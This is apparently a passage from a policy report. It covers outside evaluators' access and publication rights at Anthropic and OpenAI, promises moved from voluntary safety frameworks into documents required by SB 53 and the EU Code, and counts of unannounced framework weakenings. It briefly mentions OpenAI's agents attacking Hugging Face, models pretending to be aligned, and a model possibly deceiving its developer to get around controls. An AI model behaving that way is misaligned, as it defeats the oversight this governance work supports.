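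Who has the power to end the arrangement matters almost as much, because reviewers who fear losing access may censor themselves. METR and Redwood Research faced this pressure when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report, according to *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express.

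### The dispute over publication rights

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources said both were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October, though Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

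Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said it had told returning evaluators that they controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said that it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

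Both replies still allow a company a good deal of control over a report. A company that can't reject a report can still cut the evidence for the report's conclusions. Reuters also saw an existing contract under which evaluators could need a company's consent to publish confidential information. The definition of "confidential" matters because facts about how a company trains a model can be both trade secrets and evidence of danger.

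The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable, because evaluators can be hacked too. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole an API key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Reuters' source described two precautions under discussion, and both would make evaluators less independent. One would have company employees watch evaluators work, which could discourage other employees from speaking frankly. The other would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, so they would have more to lose by offending the only developer giving them inside access.

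In September, evaluators published an open letter calling for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had signed it by the time Reuters reported on it. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access, according to CNA. METR's terms are fairly modest because they allow companies to redact some things. Their main benefit is that readers would know how much a report leaves out.

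### METR and SecureBio at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR the next day. Six METR employees had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

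METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The first two exclusions probably don't limit its review much. The third matters more, because a new architecture could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor, and METR might have to work out the effects without knowing what caused them.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text. This is a good compromise because Anthropic can protect real secrets but risks public criticism if it redacts something merely because it's embarrassing.

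SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has much less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators and has put SecureBio in the lowest. Evaluators in that tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish their results. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

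SecureBio had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, and by October it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic would consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review. Caution is understandable with material that could help someone make a pathogen, but this arrangement gives SecureBio a reason to avoid annoying the company. A favourable verdict from SecureBio should therefore reassure readers less than the same verdict from METR.

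Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise here includes the ability to notice when a test has failed because a model was only pretending to be aligned. Expertise is a useful addition to the five conditions, since an independent reviewer can still be incompetent. Anthropic's list omits who chooses the evaluator and who can end the arrangement.

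Anthropic compared its approach to banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic picked METR and could presumably ask it to leave.

Anthropic expects evaluators to hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it shouldn't need Anthropic's money. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. Faculty may find the rule harder to follow because commercial firms usually charge for their work.

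### OpenAI's assessors

According to Punto Informatico, OpenAI committed in September to four kinds of outside assessment, from reviews of safety cases to incident investigations. The commitment covered models in training and in internal use as well as released ones. OpenAI and its assessors would agree on the scope and access before each assessment. Assessors would disclose their methods and any conflicts of interest and would control their findings, but OpenAI could protect sensitive information.

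METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation had already shown why access needs firm terms. The two groups had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A reviewer held to the original two days might have published without knowing what was missing.

The agreements of November 2026 give each assessor access suited to its task. Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, and one on whether OpenAI would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

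Apollo's agreement also has an unusual rule about publishing what Apollo learns from OpenAI's employees. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors were off for a weekend, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

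The rule guards against publishing gossip as fact. But when Apollo asks for confirmation, OpenAI learns that someone has talked, and may be able to guess who. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration. The firings may have been justified, but they could still make other employees cautious.

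The other agreements differ in how much the public will learn from them. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to independent review. METR can set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the survey of misalignment it had proposed.

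| Condition | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays | Anthropic expects evaluators to take no funding from it | Anthropic expects evaluators to take no funding from it | Unclear; assessors should disclose conflicts |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | One chapter of a Risk Report | Whatever OpenAI agrees each task needs |
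| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Needs Anthropic's approval | Varies; OpenAI can request redactions from Apollo, and Transluce can't report on internal models |
| Duration | No end date reported | One review, possibly more | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

None of the assessors has the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September. Mowshowitz points out that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. These limits matter most for problems nobody expected, which an evaluator might come across by chance while reading ordinary staff conversations. An evaluator with access to a single training run can find only what happened in that run.

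### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Both companies choose their own evaluators, but since version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, and Anthropic must brief them regularly.

The Trust can reject a reviewer it considers too friendly, but Anthropic selects the reviewer. A company that wanted a mild review could keep proposing mild reviewers until the Trust accepted one. Still, the trustees don't profit when a review helps the company sell its models, so they are better placed than its executives to judge a reviewer's independence.

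The Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, which makes it a weaker check than a regulator would be. Its approval power applies to reviewers of Risk Reports, and it isn't clear that METR's broader work inside the company requires the Trust's consent. But these powers are in the framework, so Anthropic would have to revise a public document to remove them.

### What METR's reviews found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since October 2025, a year before Anthropic announced METR's staff-level access. METR has tended to accept Anthropic's conclusions about the level of risk but dispute how the company reached them.

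In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the model's use. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR also argued that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it fully automated the work, a possibility that Anthropic had overlooked.

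METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because its own tests had since indicated that the model couldn't do this research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR could draw on both the public report and evidence from its earlier review of the same model's sabotage risk. For that earlier review, Anthropic had shown METR five redacted passages and a draft internal review, and had answered more than two dozen questions. In the sabotage review, METR (2026) also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them, which ordinary readers have no way to check.

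The October review of the August Risk Report's misalignment section was lighter, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of their text. They reported that it had made no redactions and that they hadn't changed any of their conclusions while it reviewed the draft. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but if Anthropic had vetoed publication, the public wouldn't have seen their account of the veto either. They expected different terms for future work, because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced the new access.

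For its next review, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with extensive access to internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

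METR's longer report estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. It attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, went further than the review. She said that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed already.

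If she is right, external review is mandatory for a heavily redacted Risk Report, because that requirement applies once a model crosses the threshold. But Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed it. Days later, the company published its assessment of a new model, Mythos 5.2, and still didn't treat the threshold as crossed. Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's report ruled out any confidence on this point.

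Anthropic has some grounds for disagreeing, since METR's range extends well below a doubling. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the estimate also concerned a more advanced internal model, although he considers the two reasonably close. METR could publish its disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic act on it. Even an independent reviewer can't enforce a framework when the developer has the final say on what its terms mean.

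Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to a German version of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance. METR listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and conceded that the public must rely on its judgment far more than was ideal.

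The terms of this assessment also let Anthropic redact any non-public information, while the terms it announced in October limited redactions to narrow categories defined in advance. The assessment began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR's next report should show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

### Blog posts and contracts

Anthropic announced METR's new access in a blog post. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called such measures voluntary first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". He proposed making embedded evaluators a principle of future AI legislation. OpenAI's arrangements are based on its September commitment and its agreements with the four assessors. OpenAI also presents these arrangements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which is voluntary.

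A contract can protect an evaluator better than a framework can. If Anthropic's contract with METR guarantees the right to publish and Anthropic blocks a report, METR may be able to go to court, while the public has no comparable way to enforce a voluntary framework. But the two parties can privately agree to change the contract, or it can expire. If Anthropic didn't renew METR's access, its framework would stay the same, so it wouldn't have to justify the decision under the California law on framework changes.

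OpenAI can abandon its shorter agreements even more easily, by letting them run out. OpenAI and Transluce "share the intent" to conduct a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. METR's second assessment, on monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover.

Political pressure makes it unlikely for now that either company will abruptly end its evaluators' access. ITPro reported that OpenAI announced its agreements shortly after California sued the company over incidents involving its models, and both companies would face awkward questions if they sent evaluators away. The risk will grow when public attention moves on or an evaluator publishes something damaging. A framework could prepare for that with a clause such as "If we end an evaluator's access early, we will announce it within a week, and the evaluator may publish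 its findings so far." A developer could still dismiss a critical evaluator under this clause, but it would have to announce the dismissal and couldn't stop the evaluator from publishing what it had found.

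## Promises moved to other documents or replaced by law

Many other promises, like the evaluators' agreements, are now outside the main safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second framework to meet new laws, which require some of what companies used to promise voluntarily. When a promise disappears from a safety framework, the company may have dropped it or only moved it. For the models that California's law covers, a legal duty has largely replaced voluntary promises to publish test results, but nothing in California law replaces a promise to warn the federal government that a model has become dangerous.

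### A test for substitutes

A promise has moved if its substitute has the same recipient, trigger and content, and binds the company at least as firmly. If a company deletes "We will notify the national AI institute within 72 hours if a model crosses a threshold" and puts the same sentence in a compliance document, the institute loses nothing. If the company instead promises in the compliance document to tell "appropriate authorities" about "reportable incidents", the institute may never hear that a model crossed the threshold.

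Zhu uses a looser rule. He codes a promise as relocated if a companion document still contains a counterpart, even one that covers less. The rule works for sorting hundreds of edits, but the institute can't use it to determine whether to still expect a notice.

How firmly a substitute binds a company depends on both its wording and the penalty for breaking it. A company that says it "will" do something in a voluntary policy breaks its promise if it doesn't, though no one can fine it. If that commitment moves to a legally required document and "will" becomes "may", the promise loses its force despite the legal backing, because a regulator can't fine the company for not doing something the document says it "may" do.

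The substitute also has to be in place by the time the company deletes the original promise. If a company deletes a promise in February and the substitute appears in July, the company dropped the promise for five months and then replaced it.

The test is strict enough that a company could fail it by doing something better than it promised, such as sending a fuller notice to a more competent office. The company would still have replaced the promise rather than kept it, because the original recipient would no longer get a notice it was counting on.

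### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. Anthropic was the first major developer to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company said at the time that the new document would address SB 53 and other legal requirements, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary safety policy.

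Anthropic's compliance framework covers more kinds of risk than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. On its transparency pages, Anthropic lists cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses under the framework. None of these has its own threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Two months after publishing the compliance framework, Anthropic rewrote the Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 and removed its language on security audits. In version 2.2, Anthropic had expected these audits to include independent checks of its threat models, an audit of a sample of its security controls, and regular attacks by well-known outside experts. Zhu found the nearest counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that security controls "are regularly tested and independently reviewed to ensure effectiveness".

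The substitute meets only part of the test. Its wording is arguably firmer, because the old clause promised plans for audits and the new one describes a standing practice. It is also in the document Anthropic presents as its framework under SB 53, so breaking it could lead to a fine. But the new text, as Zhu quotes it, doesn't mention a sample-based audit, set a standard for the testers, or specify who receives the findings. People outside the company lose little, since the old findings went only to management, though customers have less information about what kind of audit to expect.

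According to Zhu, Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 does not link the audit clauses to the compliance framework. A reader of the announcement and the new policy would have had no reason to look for the clauses in that framework.

It is also hard to establish when the substitute appeared. Zhu compared the old clause with version 2 of the compliance framework, dated 24 July 2026, because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document. Version 2's changelog lists revisions to the risk tiers and some terminology, but no change to the security section. The sentence was therefore probably there from the start, but readers have to rely on the changelog for this. Anthropic keeps every numbered version of its voluntary policy online, and could easily do the same for the compliance framework, which has legal force.

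In a list of criticisms that Mowshowitz reprints, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally. In Mowshowitz's summary, Dario Amodei defends both the framework and the changes to the main policy as necessary for flexibility.

Testing methods change quickly, so flexibility is a fair reason to keep technical details out of a legal document. It is a weaker reason to leave out internal use, because Stelling and colleagues note that a developer's framework is supposed to address it under SB 53. If Calvin is right, Anthropic's specific promises about internal models, such as the 30-day rule for publishing an analysis of risky ones, are all in the policy it calls voluntary.

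A company that keeps a second framework alongside the one SB 53 requires largely decides which of its promises the law protects from quiet changes. Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that SB 53 would ensure that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The law's main protection against this is a duty to publish a justification for changes, which applies to the framework a developer maintains under the statute. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to notify the US government from its other framework, and its changelog entry didn't mention the removal.

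### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is likewise its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI didn't drop any promises by publishing it, because the Preparedness Framework stayed in force. But when OpenAI rewrites the Preparedness Framework, it could replace some of the text with references to the legal document. Whether outsiders would lose anything depends on how the two texts compare.

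The legal document has a notification procedure that the Preparedness Framework lacks. OpenAI promises that when a safety incident occurs, it will analyse whether it has a legal duty to report it and whether any other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments. If the incident is reportable, the company will gather the information for "appropriate authorities within the required deadlines". This is mostly a promise to obey the law. It doesn't commit OpenAI to telling anyone that a model has reached a dangerous level of ability.

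The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, is better on when results are published. It says OpenAI publishes details of its assessments "when a model launches", whereas the Preparedness Framework sets no deadline. If that rule had applied in February 2025, OpenAI would have found it difficult to release Deep Research three weeks before its system card. The older Preparedness Framework is more specific about what OpenAI will publish, including the reasons for a deployment, so a rewrite should combine that detail with the launch deadline.

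The documents also cover different models. The legal document's coverage depends partly on how much computing power was used to train a model, and the Preparedness Framework's doesn't. A model trained with less computing power that turned out to be unexpectedly capable in biology could fall outside the legal document and still need testing under the framework. Under a computing threshold, the dispute over GPT-4.1 would have been about how much computing power was used to train it, which OpenAI knew and the public didn't.

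OpenAI says in the legal document that it will update the report on a model subject to the EU's AI Act if further training changes the model's capabilities enough to undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The company will also decide every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report, but it doesn't consider one necessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. Between full assessments, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, such as when it releases an updated model. The document has no equivalent of the Preparedness Framework's explicit rule on distilled models, but it does promise "appropriate safety margins", which critics had found missing from that framework.

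The promise to consult outside experts has the weakest substitute. The Preparedness Framework says OpenAI "will work with" them under certain conditions, but the Frontier Governance Framework says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from them. Neither document provides for a compliance audit. The Frontier Governance Framework relies on OpenAI's own compliance reviews and on outside audits and certifications of its information security.

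If OpenAI replaced its existing promises with references to the legal document, customers would get a clearer publication date, but evaluators would lose the limited assurance that the word "will" gives them.

OpenAI describes the Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of a Safety and Security Framework that it maintains for the EU. A promise could therefore remain in the full text but be missing from the summary. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest general-purpose models, could rely on that promise, but the public could not tell that it existed.

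### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers. They must publish a framework, publish a report before they make a new frontier model available to others, send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents.

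The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the Act, which is mandatory. The table compares both with the kinds of promises companies have made in their frameworks.

| Kind of promise | Law | What the developer must do | Recipient | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
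| Notification | SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| Notification | SB 53 | Summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | No |
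| Notification | EU Code | Report serious incidents | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |
| Publication | SB 53 | Publish a report on each new frontier model | Public | By release | Yes, with redactions |
| Publication | EU Code | Submit a report on each covered model | AI Office | Around release | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
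| Derivative versions | SB 53 | Publish a report on a substantially modified frontier model | Public | By release | Yes, with redactions |
| Derivative versions | EU Code | Update the report when the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | AI Office | After a new assessment | A summary at most |
| External review | SB 53 | Describe how it uses outside assessors | Public | In its framework and model reports | Yes |
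| External review | EU Code | Have independent evaluators test the model, with exceptions | AI Office, through the model report | Around release | A summary at most |
| Compliance audit | Both | No outside audit of whether it follows its framework | – | – | – |

California requires developers to publish information about their models and report accidents to the state. The EU Code requires them to send nearly everything to the AI Office, including, as Zhu notes, each new version of a framework within five business days. The public can therefore read the Californian report on a new model but may see only a summary of the European one.

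The AI Act also requires something like an early warning. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the Act's test for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. In practice that usually means 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Like Biden's executive order, this rule relies on a quantity that a company can calculate in advance, so officials learn that a large model is coming but not what it can do.

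Other states are following California. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). This deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the report still comes after an incident. Illinois also has a bill, SB 315. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the three states' approach into federal law.

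### A warning before release and a report after harm

Suppose a company has promised to notify the national AI institute before it releases any model that crosses a threshold. It then deletes the promise and explains that SB 53 now requires it to report incidents to the state.

In March, a new model crosses the biology threshold in the company's tests. The company adds safeguards and releases the model on 1 April. That summer, criminals get round the safeguards and use the model in an attack that seriously injures more than fifty people. The company discovers this on 10 September, after the danger has passed.

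Under the old promise, the company would have told the institute about the model by 31 March. Under SB 53, it must tell the Office of Emergency Services about the attack by 25 September, almost six months later. If the safeguards had held, there would have been no incident to report. The company would probably not have had to report the attack either if it had injured 40 people and caused modest damage, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

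The recipient has also changed, from a national AI institute to California's emergency office. The institute employs people who can test a model and judge whether its safeguards are strong enough, while the office is better at responding to disasters than at interpreting biology scores. California's statute allows the office to pass incident reports to the federal government, but the Legislature told it to "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security first. The institute might therefore get a report late or not at all.

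The content also differs, since a report of an attack needn't include the test results from March. The statute is clearly better than the promise only in being more binding, because the company can't delete it and can be fined for breaking it.

SB 53 reduces the loss by requiring the company to publish a report by the time it releases the model. On 1 April the institute could read a summary of the risk assessment on the company's website, but the criminals got access to the model at the same moment. The institute still lost the time before release, when it could have tested the model and asked for stronger safeguards, and the details that the company left out of the public version.

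The state will also learn of serious accidents involving models that never crossed the company's threshold, which the old promise didn't cover. A company could reasonably be proud of complying with the duty to report these accidents, as long as it didn't present it as a replacement for the promised warning.

Anthropic's deleted notice to the US government is harder to classify than this example. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of any catastrophic-risk assessments of their internal use of models, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Like Anthropic's notice, these summaries can reach officials before a model's release and without an accident. They also come on a schedule, whereas the notice had no deadline. But they go to a state office instead of a federal one, and they are triggered by a date instead of a finding that a model needs stronger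 protections. They also concern risks from the company's own use of a model, such as the model evading oversight, and a model that could help a customer build a weapon might pose little risk of that kind. Anthropic's promise fails the test on recipient, trigger and content, so it still counts as removed, even though California now receives part of what Anthropic had promised the federal government.

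### Whether law makes voluntary promises redundant

There are fairly strong reasons to leave notification and disclosure to the law. A company can edit its own framework whenever it likes, but it can't change a statute without a legislature. Duplicate promises also take work to maintain, and they can conflict. For instance, Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" to mean existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, while its compliance documents use SB 53's numerical definition. If both definitions were in one document, staff could be unsure which one triggered a report.

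This argument is strongest for publication. SB 53 requires covered developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. That requirement is firmer than OpenAI's clause on "major deployments". It also fills a gap in Google DeepMind's framework, which never promised to publish results at release. If either company deleted what it says about publishing results for those models, the public would lose some detail but would still get a report on time.

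The argument fails for notification because the laws cover too few events. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) treats plans for reporting serious incidents separately from promises to notify a government when a model crosses a red line. It found such a promise at Google DeepMind but no information on plans for reporting incidents, so a company can have one without the other. Most laws deal with incidents. For example, China's rules on generative AI require a provider to tell the authorities when it detects illegal content or misuse, according to an earlier edition from the Future of Life Institute.

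Incident-reporting laws may not cover some real incidents. The Medicare incident caused no reported death or injury, so under SB 53 it would count as a critical safety incident only if it met another criterion, such as the model deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report it to an office in California, not to the Australian government.

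The laws also leave out many models. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and several of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and could need further legislation. They add that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which suggests lawmakers expected companies to keep doing things the statute doesn't require.

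The redundancy argument barely applies to audits. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires a compliance audit, so Anthropic's annual procedural review has no legal substitute. Outside testing has a substitute in Europe, with exceptions, but not in California, where a developer that uses no outside assessors only has to say so.

The history of SB 53 suggests that voluntary promises do not discourage legislators from closing these gaps. Supporters of the redundancy view might argue that they do, because officials see companies already doing the work. But Anthropic supported the bill on the grounds that it made mandatory what responsible developers already did. A practice that companies have tried for two years is easier to write into law than an untested one, so a company that deletes a promise because a law is coming also removes some of the evidence that the law is workable.

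A law that replaces a voluntary promise can itself be repealed or overridden. According to Calvin's list of complaints, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill in 2026 that would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress passed something similar without equivalent reporting duties, a company that had deleted its voluntary promises in favour of SB 53 would have neither the promises nor the legal duties. The company could prevent this by keeping the promise and adding a sentence such as "While a law requires us to give the same notice to the same recipient, complying with that law fulfils this promise." It would then avoid sending two notices, and the promise would take effect again if the law no longer applied.

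## What counts of revisions show about outward-facing promises

Showing that promises to outsiders are the easiest to cut requires counting cuts to inward-facing promises too, because developers may have cut just as many of those. Zhu produced the fullest count so far in September 2026 and revised it in November. He found that when developers made a material change to an existing promise, they weakened, removed or moved it 75% of the time. But his published figures don't show whether this happened more often to promises to outsiders than to the rest.

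### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. He traced each promise from the older version to the newer one, which gave him 710 rows. Of these, 536 start from a promise in the older version, and 174 are promises that appear only in the newer one.

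He then checked each material change against the developer's revision account, which is the changelog, announcement or other statement it published about what it changed. He counted a change as announced if someone who read only that account would know that the promise had changed and in which direction. Meta met this standard when it weakened its rule for high-risk models in April 2026, because its changelog gave the old measure, "Do not release", and the new one, "Deploy with mitigations".

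A change is partially announced if the account mentions the promise, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft used to repeat its deeper capability tests at least every six months. Under its February 2026 framework, it repeats them only if a model's risk profile changes materially, but in the changelog Microsoft wrote only that it was "adjusting the cadence". A change is silent if the account doesn't refer to it at all, as with OpenAI's weaker promise of access for outside researchers and governments.

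Zhu reports two rates because it is debatable whether a partial announcement is enough. The strict rate counts partially announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate doesn't. The strict rate seems fairer in Microsoft's case, since a customer who read the changelog couldn't tell whether the company would now test more often or less.

### How often promises became weaker

Developers materially changed 306 of the 536 older promises. They strengthened 76 and weakened, removed or moved 230, or about 43% of all older promises. The other 230 kept the same force. The 43% figure is the most useful one for people who rely on a promise, but it is approximate because xAI accounts for four of the twelve pairs, and a promise that lasted through several of xAI's versions counts several times.

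The 75% figure also leaves out the 174 additions, which makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. With additions included, developers strengthened or added 250 promises, slightly more than the 230 they weakened, removed or moved. Not every addition is a strengthening, though, since a new sentence saying that a company "may" do something also counts as an addition.

Some of the coding rules raise the share too. Zhu counts mixed edits as weakened, and without them the share falls to 70%. The 230 also include promises that survive in another document, which isn't always a loss. And if a promise already says "will", changing the verb can only weaken it.

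### How often developers left changes out of their accounts

Eight of the twelve pairs came with a revision account. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework to 86% for Microsoft's 2026 revision.

The other four pairs are all xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves their 88 material changes out of both rates because there was no account that could have omitted them. That definition makes sense, but xAI's readers learned even less than Microsoft's. Counting xAI's changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

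On the strict reading, changelogs omitted 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings, so someone who follows a framework only through its changelogs will get too favourable an impression of it.

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations for the gaps in changelogs. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing about the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, described how specialised staff each see only their own part of the work. This would explain why the gaps exist, but not why they favour the company. The other explanation is that organisations show formal rules to outsiders but behave differently in practice, which would make them keener to advertise new rules than to mention loosened ones. Zhu finds that this fits the pattern better, but he doesn't claim that anyone hid changes on purpose. The people who write changelogs may simply be prouder of what they added.

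The strict rate may also depend on how the developer describes a revision, but the evidence is weak. The rate was 70% for the three pairs where the developer described the revision in prose and 61% for the five where it listed individual changes. A gap at least that large appears in 13% of the possible ways to divide the eight pairs into groups of three and five, so it could easily be due to chance.

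California's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks hasn't produced an obvious improvement. The average strict rate was about 63% for the three revisions before the law took effect and 68% for the five after it. Zhu argues that the law requires the wrong thing, because a company can explain at length why it revised a framework without saying what it changed. He would require developers to list every material change and its direction, which seems modest given that they must already publish a justification.

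### Third-party involvement and disclosure

Zhu sorts promises into nine categories, two of which are close to outward-facing promises. "Third-party involvement" covers external evaluation, government access and audits. "Disclosure" covers which evaluation methods and results a developer will publish, to whom, and when.

| Category | Material changes | With a revision account | Silent, strict | 95% interval | Silent, lenient |
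|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party involvement | 20 | 17 | 59% | 36–78% | 41% |
| Disclosure | 47 | 42 | 69% | 54–81% | 29% |
| Scope of evaluation | 30 | 28 | 46% | 30–64% | 25% |
| Trigger and threshold | 69 | 60 | 60% | 47–71% | 18% |
| Method | 65 | 58 | 72% | 60–82% | 41% |
| Consequence of a result | 60 | 57 | 53% | 40–65% | 28% |
| Governance | 86 | 67 | 78% | 66–86% | 36% |
| Security | 34 | 29 | 55% | 38–72% | 24% |
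| Mitigation | 69 | 34 | 71% | 54–83% | 29% |
| All | 480 | 392 | 64% | 59–69% | 30% |

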